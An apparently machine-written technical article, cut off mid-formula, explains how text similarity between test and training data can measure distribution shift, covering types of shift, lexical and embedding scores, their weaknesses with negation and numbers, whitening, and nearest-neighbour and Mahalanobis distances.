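# Text similarity between test and training data as a measure of distribution shift

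## Distribution shift and the idea of distance from the training data

In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced a model's training data and the process that produces the data on which the model is later tested or used. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis on the subject, gives the example of a translation system that was trained mostly on news articles and now has to translate social media comments. Models usually make more mistakes after a shift. The increase is hard to measure because counting mistakes requires correct answers, which are often unavailable for new data.

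Text similarity can serve as a rough measure of distribution shift. A program compares the new texts with the training texts, either by the words they share or by their embeddings (vectors that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings lie close together). It then converts the result into a distance, which is larger when the texts are less alike. Researchers have used such distances to flag individual inputs, predict a model's accuracy on a new dataset, weight benchmark questions differently, and look for test questions that had already appeared in the training data. How much a large distance matters depends on what has shifted and on what the user wants to know.

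### Why a score on held-out data does not carry over

Developers normally test a model on data held out from training. For example, they might collect 50,000 film reviews, train on 40,000 and measure accuracy on the other 10,000. This gives a fair estimate of the error to expect on further reviews from the same source. Let x be a text, y its correct answer, and p(x, y) the probability that the source produces that pair. The average error on the held-out data estimates the expected error under p, and a larger held-out set only makes that estimate more precise. If new texts come from a source with a different distribution q, the user needs the expected error under q, where kinds of text that were rare in p may be common. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines test data as in-distribution when texts and answers have the same joint probability in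 training and in testing. If these probabilities differ, a low error on the original sample is not a reliable guide to the error on the new data.

The gap between a model's score on held-out data and its score on other datasets can be large, small or reversed, and the held-out score alone does not show which to expect. In *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2023) trained the language model BERT on one dataset at a time, then tested it on held-out items from that dataset and on other datasets for the same task. A model trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, scored 0.86 on SQuAD and 0.51 on questions about news articles (the score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives credit for partly correct answers). A classifier trained to sort IMDb film reviews into positive and negative fell only from 0.90 accuracy to 0.87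 on Yelp customer reviews. The model trained on the news questions scored higher on SQuAD (0.77) than on its own held-out questions (0.66), probably because SQuAD is easier.

One reason is that models learn shortcuts. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first or contradicts it. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* describes how crowd workers asked to write contradicting sentences often just added "not" or "never", and how models learned to treat negation as a sign of contradiction. This shortcut works on held-out sentences by the same workers because they were written the same way, but it fails on texts where a sentence containing "not" does follow from the one before. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023) therefore warn in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification* that biases in the data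 may inflate the high accuracies of language models.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

We can factorise the joint probability of a text x and an answer y in two ways. One is p(x) p(y | x), how often each text occurs times the chance of each answer given the text. The other is p(y) p(x | y), how often each answer occurs times the chance of each text given the answer. The three standard kinds of shift each change one of these factors.

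- Covariate shift: q(x) differs from p(x), while q(y | x) = p(y | x). A model that sorts tweets about a politician into positive and negative starts to receive longer tweets, because Twitter has raised its length limit, but what makes a tweet positive is the same as before.
- Label shift, or prior probability shift: q(y) differs from p(y), while q(x | y) = p(x | y). The politician falls out of favour and the share of positive tweets drops from a half to a tenth, though positive tweets still read the way positive tweets used to.
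- Concept shift: q(y | x) differs from p(y | x). A review site moves its cut-off, and a three-star review that counted as positive in the training data now counts as negative.

The tweet-length case comes from *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023), which also uses a moved threshold to describe concept shift. Concept shift can happen without an official change of rules. A sentence with a reclaimed slur may be abuse from one speaker and banter from another, so two groups of annotators can give the same words different labels.

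Label shift and covariate shift are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. When positive tweets become rarer, the mix of texts usually changes too, so q(x) differs from p(x). The probability of an answer given the text can also change. Suppose the tweet "What a week for the senator" makes up the same share of positive tweets as of negative ones. Its chance of being positive is 50% when half of all tweets are positive, but 10% when only a tenth are, even though "positive" still means the same thing. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* notes that both assumptions can hold at once when the text fully determines the answer. A program that compares texts uses only x, so it can detect covariate shift directly, but label shift only through the changed mix of texts. It can't detect a change in the correct answers if the texts stay the same.

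Sometimes none of the answers a model can give is correct for a new input, as when a classifier for politics and sport receives a recipe. Many researchers call this semantic shift. Tamang and colleagues count it as a form of concept shift, while *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a dataset for document classifiers, treats them as separate.

Researchers use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) even more loosely. Pokharel and Agrawal found it applied to anything from a different dataset for the same task to another subset of the same dataset. This can lead to mistakes. The RVL-CDIP audit reports that other research teams treated receipts and business cards as out-of-distribution for RVL-CDIP classifiers, although the dataset's "budget" category contains receipts and its "resume" category contains business cards. The teams had no way to know this because the dataset's creators had never published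 definitions of the categories.

Even with good documentation, the line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data may be arbitrary. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) changed the brightness of test photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%. They could find no principled step at which the photographs became out-of-distribution.

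### Three questions about a test item

People use a similarity score to answer three different questions: whether an item comes from a different source than the training data, whether the model will get it wrong, and whether the training data already contain the item or a close copy. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others.

A detector that perfectly identified each review's source would still be a poor way to find the errors of the film-review classifier described above. Pokharel and Agrawal used test sets of 909 reviews each from IMDb and Yelp. The detector would flag all 909 Yelp reviews, but on their accuracy figures the classifier labels about 790 of those (87%) correctly. The detector would also pass about 90 IMDb reviews that the classifier gets wrong, so it would catch only a little over half of all the errors.

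Guérin and colleagues ran this experiment on image classifiers, with 27 test collections and two neural networks, and gave a simulated detector the true source of every image. In one group of tests, the network had no labels for the classes in the foreign images, so all its answers on them were wrong. This is the easiest case for a source detector, but the median share of errors it caught was still below 93%, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. The detector caught a smaller share when the foreign images were brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of familiar ones. The same limit applies to text, because a source detector cannot catch an error on an item from the training source.

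Whether the item itself appears in the training data is another separate question. Suppose a teacher's exam questions end up on a website, and a developer's training data include a copy of that website. The exam may be unlike the rest of the training data, yet the model can answer it from memory. A new question by the same teacher, on the same topic and in the same style, would have no copy in the training data. A close match in the training data gives some reassurance to someone who wants to rely on the model's answer, but someone who wants to know how the model performs on new problems should discount a correct answer because of it.

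### Grading a score on items and on datasets

A distance can describe one item or a whole dataset. A company might compute a distance for each customer message and send the distant ones to a human reader. A hospital considering buying a classifier might want a single number for how far its notes, taken together, are from the vendor's training notes. Researchers evaluate the two kinds of distance with different statistics.

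For datasets, studies mostly use correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together. Suppose a model's accuracy is 90%, 85% and 60% on three test sets at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from the training data. Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points come to a straight line, is about −0.93. Rank correlation uses only the order, and it is exactly −1 here because accuracy falls with each increase in distance. Three datasets provide only weak evidence, because this order would occur by chance one time in six if distance were unrelated to accuracy.

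For individual items, the usual statistic is AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model gets two items wrong, at distances 0.6 and 0.3, and two right, at 0.4 and 0.2. The wrong item is more distant in three of the four possible pairs of a wrong and a right item, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) report a result close to guessing in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used distance in its internal features to pick out photographs of dogs, and got an AUROC of 0.537. The classifier had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped.

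The main alternative to distance for single items is confidence, the probability a classifier gives to the answer it chooses. A sentiment classifier that assigns 0.93 to "positive" and 0.07 to "negative" answers "positive" with confidence 0.93. Confidence takes very little computation, but it can be very high even when the answer is wrong. Li and colleagues point out that a cat-and-dog classifier may confidently mislabel an airplane if the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs.

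Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, compared distance with classifier confidence on text. They trained a classifier on IMDb reviews and used each measure to tell Yelp reviews from IMDb ones. Distance to the nearest training items reached an AUROC of 97.5%, while confidence reached 76.0%. Distance did less well on harder material, with an AUROC of 80.1% on news headlines about topics missing from the training data and 67.6% on nonsense headlines made by shuffling words from familiar topics.

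Baran and colleagues computed these figures with embeddings from the classifier itself, so this version of the method does need the model. They counted items from another source as the positive cases. If they had counted the classifier's errors instead, the same distances would have produced a different AUROC, possibly a much lower one.

Which method works better may also depend on the kind of shift. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) compared confidence with methods that estimate how probable a text is under the training distribution. Those methods were better at detecting changes in background features such as style, while confidence was better at detecting changes in the meaning relevant to the task. Baran and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour distance outperformed confidence on both kinds of shift, so the pattern may not hold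 for every measure of unfamiliarity.

A distance that is nearly useless on single items can still separate datasets. Suppose it has an AUROC of 0.6 for telling two sources of reviews apart, and its values follow bell curves of equal width. The two averages then differ by about a third of a standard deviation. That is too little to tell which source a single review came from, but with a thousand reviews from each source, the difference is around eight times its standard error, which is very unlikely to be chance. However, an average can hide how distances vary within a dataset. A dataset of slightly unusual items can have the same average distance as one in which 90% of the items are ordinary and 10% are wholly foreign, and a user would want to treat these two datasets very differently.

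### What a comparison of texts requires

The practical argument for text similarity is that it requires little. To measure accuracy, a team needs correct answers for the test items, which may take experts weeks to produce. Measuring confidence doesn't require answers, but it does require running the model. Comparing texts requires neither, provided that any embeddings come from another model. A team can therefore compare texts before deployment, or before training a model, for instance to choose between two candidate training sets. Pokharel and Agrawal give the unavailability of trained models as their reason for studying such measures.

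The method needs the training texts, or a sample of them, so a user who has the model but not its training data cannot apply it. The sample can be small. Pokharel and Agrawal drew only twenty texts each from the training and test data and averaged the 400 pairwise scores, though twenty texts will miss most of the variety in a large collection.

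## Scoring how alike two texts are

A distance between a test set and a training set is built from scores for pairs of texts, one from each set. Both lexical scores, which use shared words, and embedding scores can mislead, as a small example shows.

Suppose a sentiment classifier's training data include the reviews "the battery lasts all day" (positive) and "the battery died in an hour" (negative), and the classifier is then given two new reviews, "the battery never lasts all day" and "a superb novel". The first contains every word of the positive training review but is negative. The second shares no words with either training review, but a classifier built on a pretrained language model should handle it easily because "superb" is nearly always praise.

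### Lexical scores

Jaccard similarity is the simplest lexical score. If A and B are the sets of different words in two texts, then

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of words found in both texts divided by the number found in either. The battery complaint shares five words with the positive review, and the two texts contain six different words between them, so J = 5/6. With the negative review it shares only "the" and "battery" out of ten words, so J = 2/10. A program that gave each new review the label of its most similar training review would call the complaint positive. For "a superb novel" both scores are 0, so they give no guidance.

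Jaccard similarity counts "the" as much as "battery". TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) gives less weight to words that occur in many texts. The weight of word w in text d is

weight(w, d) = tf(w, d) × log(N / df(w)),

where tf(w, d) is how often w occurs in d, N is the number of texts in the collection, and df(w) is the number of those texts that contain w. Each text becomes a vector with one weight per word of the vocabulary. The score for two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors,

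cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and |u| is the length of u.

If a program counts all four reviews as the collection and uses natural logarithms, "the" gets a weight of 0.29, "lasts" gets 0.69 and "never" gets 1.39. The cosine between the complaint and the positive review is then 0.67. Plain word counts would give 0.91, so the extra weight on "never" lowers the similarity. But programs often take the vocabulary and document counts from the training texts alone, and drop any word that does not appear in them. Neither training review contains "never", so the complaint gets the same vector as the positive review and the cosine is 1. A large training set would contain "never", but in so many texts that its weight would be low. TF-IDF is good at matching topics because topic words tend to be rare, but negations are common and so get little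 weight.

N-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, bring in some word order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have a Jaccard similarity of 1 on single words and 0 on pairs of words (bigrams). In the battery example, longer n-grams lower the misleading score:

| Score | Complaint and positive review | Complaint and negative review |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard, single words | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| TF-IDF cosine, all four reviews | 0.67 | 0.03 |
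| Jaccard, bigrams | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Jaccard, trigrams | 0.17 | 0 |

The positive review is still the closer match in every row. Long n-grams rarely match by chance, so developers use them to filter copies of test questions out of training data. But they miss text that says the same thing in different words. For example, "The phone keeps its charge until night" means much the same as "the battery lasts all day", but the two share only the word "the".

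*The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) measured this weakness on quiz questions. Each reference question had two paraphrases and two distractors, which are questions that reuse its wording but have a different answer. For "What process converts glucose into energy in cells?", one paraphrase asks which process produces ATP from sugar molecules, and one distractor asks which process stores glucose in cells. Bigram overlap identified 4.5% of the paraphrases and 53.7% of the distractors as similar to the reference question. The distractors were designed to produce false matches, so such matches should be less common in ordinary text.

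### Embedding scores

One simple way to embed a text is to average the vectors of its words. Word2vec, a model from 2013, has one vector for each word, learned from the words that tend to occur near it, so "superb" lies close to "excellent". *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) gives the formula as

φ(a) = (1 / |S(a)|) Σ word2vec(w), summed over the words w in S(a),

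where S(a) lists the words of text a, with repeats, and leaves out any that word2vec has no vector for.

Averaging places "a superb novel" closer to training reviews that use other words of praise, but it still leaves the complaint close to the positive review. If m is the average vector of the positive review's five words and v is the vector for "never", the complaint's vector is (5m + v)/6, which is only a sixth of the way from m to v. Adding "never" to a 99-word review would move its average only a hundredth of the way. Averaging also discards word order, and "battery" has the same vector in a phone review as in a report of an assault.

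Sentence encoders are neural networks that compute a vector for each word in its context, then reduce these to a single vector for the text. Some average the vectors, and others use only the last token's vector (a token is a word or piece of a word). *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods by checking whether a text is closer to its paraphrase than to a distractor with similar wording. Averaging generally did better, and its advantage was clearer on one of the two benchmarks.

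Developers usually train sentence encoders contrastively, which means that they pull similar texts together and push dissimilar ones apart. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, name SBERT and SimCSE as early examples, and note that later developers extended the method to large language models. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, used a typical loss. For a text A, its partner P and a set of candidates D that includes P,

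loss = −log [ exp(s(A, P)/τ) / Σ exp(s(A, D)/τ) ],

where s is cosine similarity and τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences.

With τ = 0.05, as in Adeola's training, a partner similarity of 0.9 and a single other candidate at 0.8 give a loss of 0.13. If the other candidate is at 0.5, the loss is 0.0003, so training barely pushes it further away. This may explain part of the trouble with negation. If the other candidates for "the battery lasts all day" are about hotels and novels, the encoder can reach a low loss by matching topic alone, even if it places "the battery never lasts all day" in nearly the same spot. Developers have to include such near-copies among the candidates to prevent this.

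An encoder's similarity scores depend on how it was trained. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out that an encoder trained to place paraphrases close together will not necessarily place a question near its correct answer, because the two are worded very differently.

Cosine similarity also depends on how the encoder scales its dimensions. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1) have a cosine of 0.8. If we multiply the first coordinate of each by ten, the cosine rises to 0.99. Harald Steck and colleagues showed in 2024 that training doesn't determine this scaling for some linear models, because scalings that give different cosines can give the same predictions. Training an encoder on cosine similarity itself constrains the scaling more, but a cosine of 0.8 from one encoder still doesn't necessarily indicate the same degree of similarity as 0.8 from another.

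### Testing scores against human ratings

Benchmarks for semantic textual similarity (STS) test encoders against human ratings. Annotators rate pairs of sentences, typically from 0 to 5, and researchers compute the correlation between these ratings and the cosine similarities of the encoder's embeddings. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) describes the scale divided by five, so that it runs from 0 to 1. A pair on different topics gets 0, a pair on the same topic gets 0.2, and a pair that shares some details gets 0.4. At 0.6 the sentences are roughly equivalent but differ in something important, at 0.8 they differ only in unimportant details, and at 1 they are completely equivalent.

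On this scale, annotators could reasonably give "the battery lasts all day" and "the battery never lasts all day" about 0.5, since the sentences share a topic and most details. But a sentiment classifier must give them opposite labels. An encoder can therefore do well on STS without separating texts that a particular task needs to tell apart.

Current encoders match the ratings well in English. *HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) had people rate samples of 30 to 50 pairs from existing STS benchmarks. On the four English sets, their ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with the benchmarks' own ratings, while the best of 13 encoders reached 0.89. The higher score doesn't establish that the encoder understands the sentences better than people do, because the correlation between two annotators' ratings was only 0.58 to 0.77, and an encoder can fit the habits of a benchmark's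 raters. On the one Arabic set, people reached 0.68 and the best encoder 0.41.

The wording of a benchmark also affects scores. *PTEB* (2025) tested encoders on paraphrased texts from 20 datasets, and the encoders' average score fell on 18 of the datasets.

Raters disagree partly because two sentences can be alike in one respect and unlike in another. For the C-STS dataset, annotators rated each pair twice, once under a condition that made the sentences similar and once under a condition that made them dissimilar. Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement*, found that raters can disagree even when the condition is stated. When the condition is the number of objects, some raters treat 2 and 3 as similar because they are close, and others treat them as dissimilar because they are unequal. Zhang and colleagues checked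 300 items by hand and judged 23% of the original ratings inaccurate.

### Negation, numbers and small edits

Cao tested eight recent encoders and two older ones on negation. For each sentence in an STS benchmark, a program produced a negated version, and Cao checked whether the encoder placed the original closer to its negation or to the sentence the benchmark paired it with. When the paired sentence was on a different topic or shared little beyond the topic (rated 0 to 0.2), the negation was closer in 99.27% of cases on average. This may be reasonable, since the negated sentence at least has the same topic. The results are more worrying for near-paraphrases (rated 0.8 to 1), where the paraphrase was closer in 77.25% of cases and the negation was closer in nearly a quarter.

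Developers can reduce the problem. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) retrains an encoder on examples chosen to teach it negation. Cao instead estimated how much each dimension of an embedding helps to separate paraphrases from negations, and gave the helpful dimensions more weight. Cao recommends using the new weights only for tasks that depend on negation, because other tasks depend more on topic. Anyone measuring distribution shift also has to decide whether negation matters for their purpose. A high similarity between the battery complaint and the positive training review correctly indicates that the classifier has been trained on reviews of this kind, but it doesn't show that the two reviews deserve the same answer.

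Encoders also handle numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 encoders on 1,000 questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For example, the answers to "Who owns over 15% of the company?" gave Alice either a 20% stake or a 5% stake. On average, the encoders placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Encoders built on large language models scored 56%, and older designs scored 51%. Average accuracy was 62% for numbers such as 0.5 but at chance level for four-digit integers.

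This test requires some reasoning, because the encoder has to relate "over 15%" to 20%. Opitz and Michail tested 24 encoders on easier comparisons, such as whether they place "2 meters" nearer to "2.5 meters" than to "7 meters". The encoders were right 68% of the time on average, and the best was right 75% of the time. Two widely used encoders placed "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because "2.5" and "7.5" are similar strings. Larger and generally stronger encoders did not do clearly better.

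Training an encoder on tables can help it handle numbers. *TabEmbed* (2026) scores the similarity between values and conditions such as "Revenue greater than 500". With the general-purpose encoder Qwen3-Embedding, the similarity often had little or no correlation with whether a value met the condition. The correlation was much higher with an encoder trained on tables.

Small edits can change a text's meaning even when they involve neither negations nor numbers. For about 83,000 passages, Adeola had a language model produce a faithful rewrite in a different style and a near-copy with one fact changed. One near-copy, for example, replaced a magnesium surface with a beryllium one. On the 8,327 passages held out for testing, an encoder with 80 million parameters placed the near-copy closer to the original than the faithful rewrite in 99.58% of cases. Average similarity to the original was 0.99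 for near-copies and 0.83 for faithful rewrites. Vulnerable and patched versions of a program pose the same problem, since they may differ by only a few tokens.

The 99.58% figure partly reflects text length. The rewrites averaged 574 words and the originals 116, and longer rewrites had lower similarities. But the near-copy was closer on average even in the quarter of cases with the least expansion, so length does not account for the whole effect. The figure also comes from only one small encoder. Adeola's further training of that encoder raised the share of correct choices from 0.42% to 29.37%, but it lowered the accuracy of a classifier that used the embeddings from 71% to 53% on a standard natural language inference benchmark.

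Length affects lexical scores as well. A text with 10 distinct words has a Jaccard similarity of only 0.1 with a text of 100 distinct words, even if the longer text contains all 10. Encoders also cut off long inputs. Adeola's encoder read at most 1,024 tokens, and 16.8% of the rewrites were longer. Splitting long texts into passages of similar length before comparing them greatly reduces both problems.

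### Crowded embeddings and whitening

In some encoders, the vectors of all texts point in roughly the same direction, which makes unrelated texts look similar. Kawin Ethayarajh described this property, called anisotropy, in 2019 for the word vectors inside three early language models, BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. Cao's results show what this can look like. Sentence pairs that people had rated 0 to 0.2 mostly had cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, but for the E5 family of encoders the range was 0.6 to 1. (Cao plotted the cosines and did not measure how widely the vectors themselves spread.) A threshold of 0.7 would therefore pass many unrelated pairs with one encoder and few with another.

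Embeddings can crowd into similar directions because they share a component. Suppose every embedding is the sum of a vector c, which is the same for all texts, and a vector e, which differs from text to text. If c has a squared length of 3, each e has a squared length of 1, and all of these vectors are at right angles to each other, then any two texts have a cosine similarity of 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Subtracting c from every embedding reduces the similarity to 0.

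Whitening makes this correction and also evens out the spread in different directions. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the embeddings of a sample of texts, written as rows, with mean μ and covariance matrix C. We can write C = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular directions and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variance of the embeddings along each one. The whitened embedding is

x̃ = (x − μ) U Λ^(−1/2).

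Subtracting μ removes what the embeddings share. Multiplying by U expresses the result in the new directions, and multiplying by Λ^(−1/2) divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. For example, if two coordinates have variances 9 and 0.25, the program divides them by 3 and 0.5. After whitening, the sample has mean 0, variance 1 in every direction and no correlation between directions.

With a 384-dimensional encoder, the formula needs at least 385 texts, and many more for stable estimates. With the twenty texts that Pokharel and Agrawal drew from each dataset, at least 365 directions would have zero variance, and the formula would divide by zero. Common remedies are to keep only the directions with the largest variances or to add a small constant to every variance. Whitening can also amplify noise, because a direction in which texts hardly differ gets as much influence as any other.

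Whether whitening helps depends on how the user applies the scores. In the calculation above, subtracting c changes every cosine but not the order of each text's neighbours. That step therefore wouldn't help a user find the closest training review, but it might help a lot if the user compares scores to a fixed threshold.

Whitening is also unlikely to fix the trouble with numbers. Opitz and Michail fitted a regression to reweight each encoder's dimensions, using the true differences between measurements. This raised the average Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, only from 0.33 to 0.36. Whitening reweights dimensions without access to the true differences, so there is little reason to expect it to do better.

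### Similarity in a model's behaviour

Another approach compares what a model does with two texts. Uzunoğlu and colleagues call two items similar when the model gives them similar probability distributions over possible outputs. If p and q are the distributions for the two items, their predictive similarity is

S = exp( −(τ/2) [ KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p) ] ).

KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) over the outputs, weighted by p. It is 0 when the distributions p and q are identical and grows as they become more different. Uzunoğlu and colleagues set the scaling factor τ to one divided by the median of the bracketed sum over all pairs.

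For the battery reviews, suppose τ = 1 and a classifier gives "the battery lasts all day" a 95% chance of being positive, "a superb novel" 97% and "the battery never lasts all day" 10%. The predictive similarity of the positive battery review is then 0.99 with the book review and 0.11 with the complaint, as a user of the classifier would want. But if the classifier does not account for "never" and gives the complaint a 90% chance of being positive, the similarity with the complaint rises to 0.98, and the user gets no warning of the error.

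On the quiz questions, predictive similarity picked out 77.7% of the paraphrases and only 2.1% of the distractors. Cosine similarity with MiniLM, a small sentence encoder, picked out 54.1% of the paraphrases and 21.1% of the distractors. A much larger encoder, gte-Qwen2-7B, did worse than MiniLM, with 26.9% and 33.5%. Predictive similarity had a smaller advantage when Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the scores to sort questions by subject. On high-school questions from the benchmark MMLU, agreement with the true subjects was 55.4 for predictive similarity and 47.4 for MiniLM, on a scale where 100 is perfect and random grouping gives about 0.

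Uzunoğlu and colleagues made all of these comparisons between items of the same benchmark, not between test items and training data, so their results do not show that predictive similarity would measure distribution shift better than embeddings do. Measuring shift this way would also require running the model on the training items, where it may behave unusually because it has already been fitted to their answers.

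The method is also less convenient than comparing texts directly, because it needs the model's output probabilities. For answers longer than one token, the version in *The Flaw of Averages* needs the correct answers as well. The scores also differ between models. Similarities from two models in the same family had an average rank correlation of 0.58 across benchmarks, and only 0.24 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning.

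## From pairs of texts to a distance from the training set

Comparing a test item with a million training texts produces a million similarity scores, one for each text. These scores must be combined into a single distance, and the choice of method can change which of two test items is measured as further from the training data.

### Combining the scores for one test item

Let s₁, …, sₙ be the cosine similarities between a test item and the n training items, and let s₍₁₎ ≥ s₍₂₎ ≥ … be the same scores from highest to lowest. Four common rules are:

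| Rule | Distance |
|---|---|
| Mean over the training set | 1 − (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n |
| Single nearest neighbour | 1 − s₍₁₎ |
| Mean of the k nearest | 1 − (s₍₁₎ + … + s₍ₖ₎)/k |
| Mean of the top p per cent | the same, with k = pn/100 |

Suppose a training set has five reviews, one of a phone and four of books. Test item P is another phone review, with similarities of 0.95, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. Test item Q is "I would buy this again", which is a little like every review and has a similarity of 0.40 with all five. The rules give these distances:

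| Rule | P | Q | Closer item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over the training set | 0.73 | 0.60 | Q |
| Single nearest neighbour | 0.05 | 0.60 | P |
| Mean of the 2 nearest (top 40%) | 0.48 | 0.60 | P |
| Mean of the 3 nearest (top 60%) | 0.62 | 0.60 | Q |

Even going from two neighbours to three reverses the ranking. Each rule assumes something different about the training data, so the right choice depends on which assumption holds.

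Using the mean similarity to the training set assumes that the training data form a single group. If we scale all embeddings to length 1, the mean similarity between a test embedding z and the training items is z · μ, where μ is the average training embedding. This ranks test items by how closely they point towards μ, but there may be no training text near μ. Suppose half the training texts are recipes with the embedding (1, 0) and half are football reports with the embedding (0, 1). An exact copy of a recipe has a mean similarity of 0.5. An article about stadium food, with the embedding (0.71, 0.71), has a mean similarity of 0.71, so it is ranked closer to the training data than the copied recipe.

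If a test item's distance from the training set is its distance to the nearest training item, one similar training item is enough to make it count as familiar. This works for finding copies, but that one training item may be mislabelled or so unusual that the model learned little from it. Averaging the distances to the k nearest training items reduces this risk, but it relies on every kind of text in the training data occurring at least k times. If the training data contains only three phone reviews and k is 10, at least seven of a new phone review's neighbours will be about something else.

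The top p per cent rule assumes that each kind of text makes up at least p per cent of the training data. Mishra and Arunkumar (2021), in *How Robust are Model Rankings*, tried settings from 1% to 100% on film reviews. At 100%, the averages moved towards 0.5 and varied less, so they distinguished the test items less well. The 25% setting, which they used for some of their WOOD Score results, is still broad. If a training set covers ten equally common topics, at least 60% of the items in the top quarter come from topics other than the test item's.

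Fixing k and fixing p also have different effects when the training set grows. If a developer adds more texts from the same source, a test item's 10 nearest neighbours will usually be closer, so its distance falls, while the average over the nearest 1% stays roughly the same. Distances with a fixed k are therefore comparable between two training sets only if the sets are similar in size or the user draws samples of equal size from both.

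Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, used the distance to the kth neighbour alone. They measured straight-line distance between embeddings scaled to length 1. For a pair with cosine similarity s, this distance is √(2 − 2s), so it ranks pairs in the same order as 1 − s. In their tests on images, the kth neighbour and the average of k neighbours performed about equally well. Scaling the embeddings mattered much more. Familiar images tended to have longer embeddings than unfamiliar ones, so without scaling, two familiar images could be far apart just because both embeddings were long.

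### Class centres and Mahalanobis distance

If the training items have labels, a program can average the embeddings in each class c to get a centre μ_c. The distance of a test item with embedding z is 1 − max_c cos(z, μ_c). This needs only one comparison per class, but it assumes that each class forms one compact group. For example, a "negative" class that contains battery complaints and reviews of dull novels has a centre somewhere between the two.

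Mahalanobis distance also takes account of how widely the embeddings spread in each direction. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, give the formula for text as

d(x) = min (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c), with the minimum over the classes c,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings around their class centres. (Strictly, this is the squared distance.) Suppose there is one class with its centre at (0, 0), a variance of 9 in the first direction and a variance of 0.25 in the second. The point (3, 0) has d = 3²/9 = 1, and the point (0, 1.5) has d = 1.5²/0.25 = 9. The second point is nearer in a straight line, but it lies in a direction in which training texts hardly vary. With only one class, the formula gives the same result as whitening the embeddings and taking the squared length.

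The formula assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. It also requires inverting the covariance matrix Σ, which has 295,296 distinct entries for 768-dimensional embeddings, and the inversion can be numerically unstable. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) stabilises the inversion by adding a small constant to every variance, as in whitening. Its version uses one centre for the whole training set, so it needs no labels, but it assumes that all the training data form one cloud.

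Podolskiy and colleagues tested the class-based version on CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant. The set covers 150 intents and also includes requests that fit none of them. After the language model RoBERTa was trained to recognise the intents, Mahalanobis distance separated out the requests that fit none of them with an AUROC of 98.4%, compared with 97.1% for the classifier's confidence. Some errors were requests close in meaning to a known intent. For example, the detector wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message", which is close to the known intent of sending a text message.

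Sun and colleagues found that image embeddings within each class failed a statistical test for the bell shape. They also compared the two distances on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, using the same network. The kth-neighbour distance reached an average AUROC of 84%, but Mahalanobis distance reached only 55%. They attribute poor results with Mahalanobis-type distances on ImageNet to the number of classes and the complexity of the data, which make bell-shaped clouds a worse approximation. The bell-shape assumption may fit a dataset of a few narrow intents much better.

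### Distances between whole datasets

A simple dataset-level distance is the average of the test items' individual distances. Other measures compare the two collections as wholes.

Mean pairwise cosine distance is the average cosine distance over every pair of a test text and a training text. For embeddings of length 1, it equals 1 − ū · v̄, where ū and v̄ are the average embeddings of the two datasets, so it does not depend on how the texts are spread around those averages. In the earlier example, a fresh sample of recipes and football reports has a distance of 0.5 from the training set, although it comes from the same source, while a test set of only stadium-food articles has a distance of 0.29.

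Small samples make this measure noisy but don't bias it, provided that the user draws the two samples independently. The noise can be larger than expected from the number of pairs. Pokharel and Agrawal's 400 scores came from only forty texts, so one odd text affects twenty scores.

Wasserstein distance is the least total movement needed to turn one collection of points into the other. If u₁, …, uₘ are the test embeddings and v₁, …, vₙ the training embeddings, then

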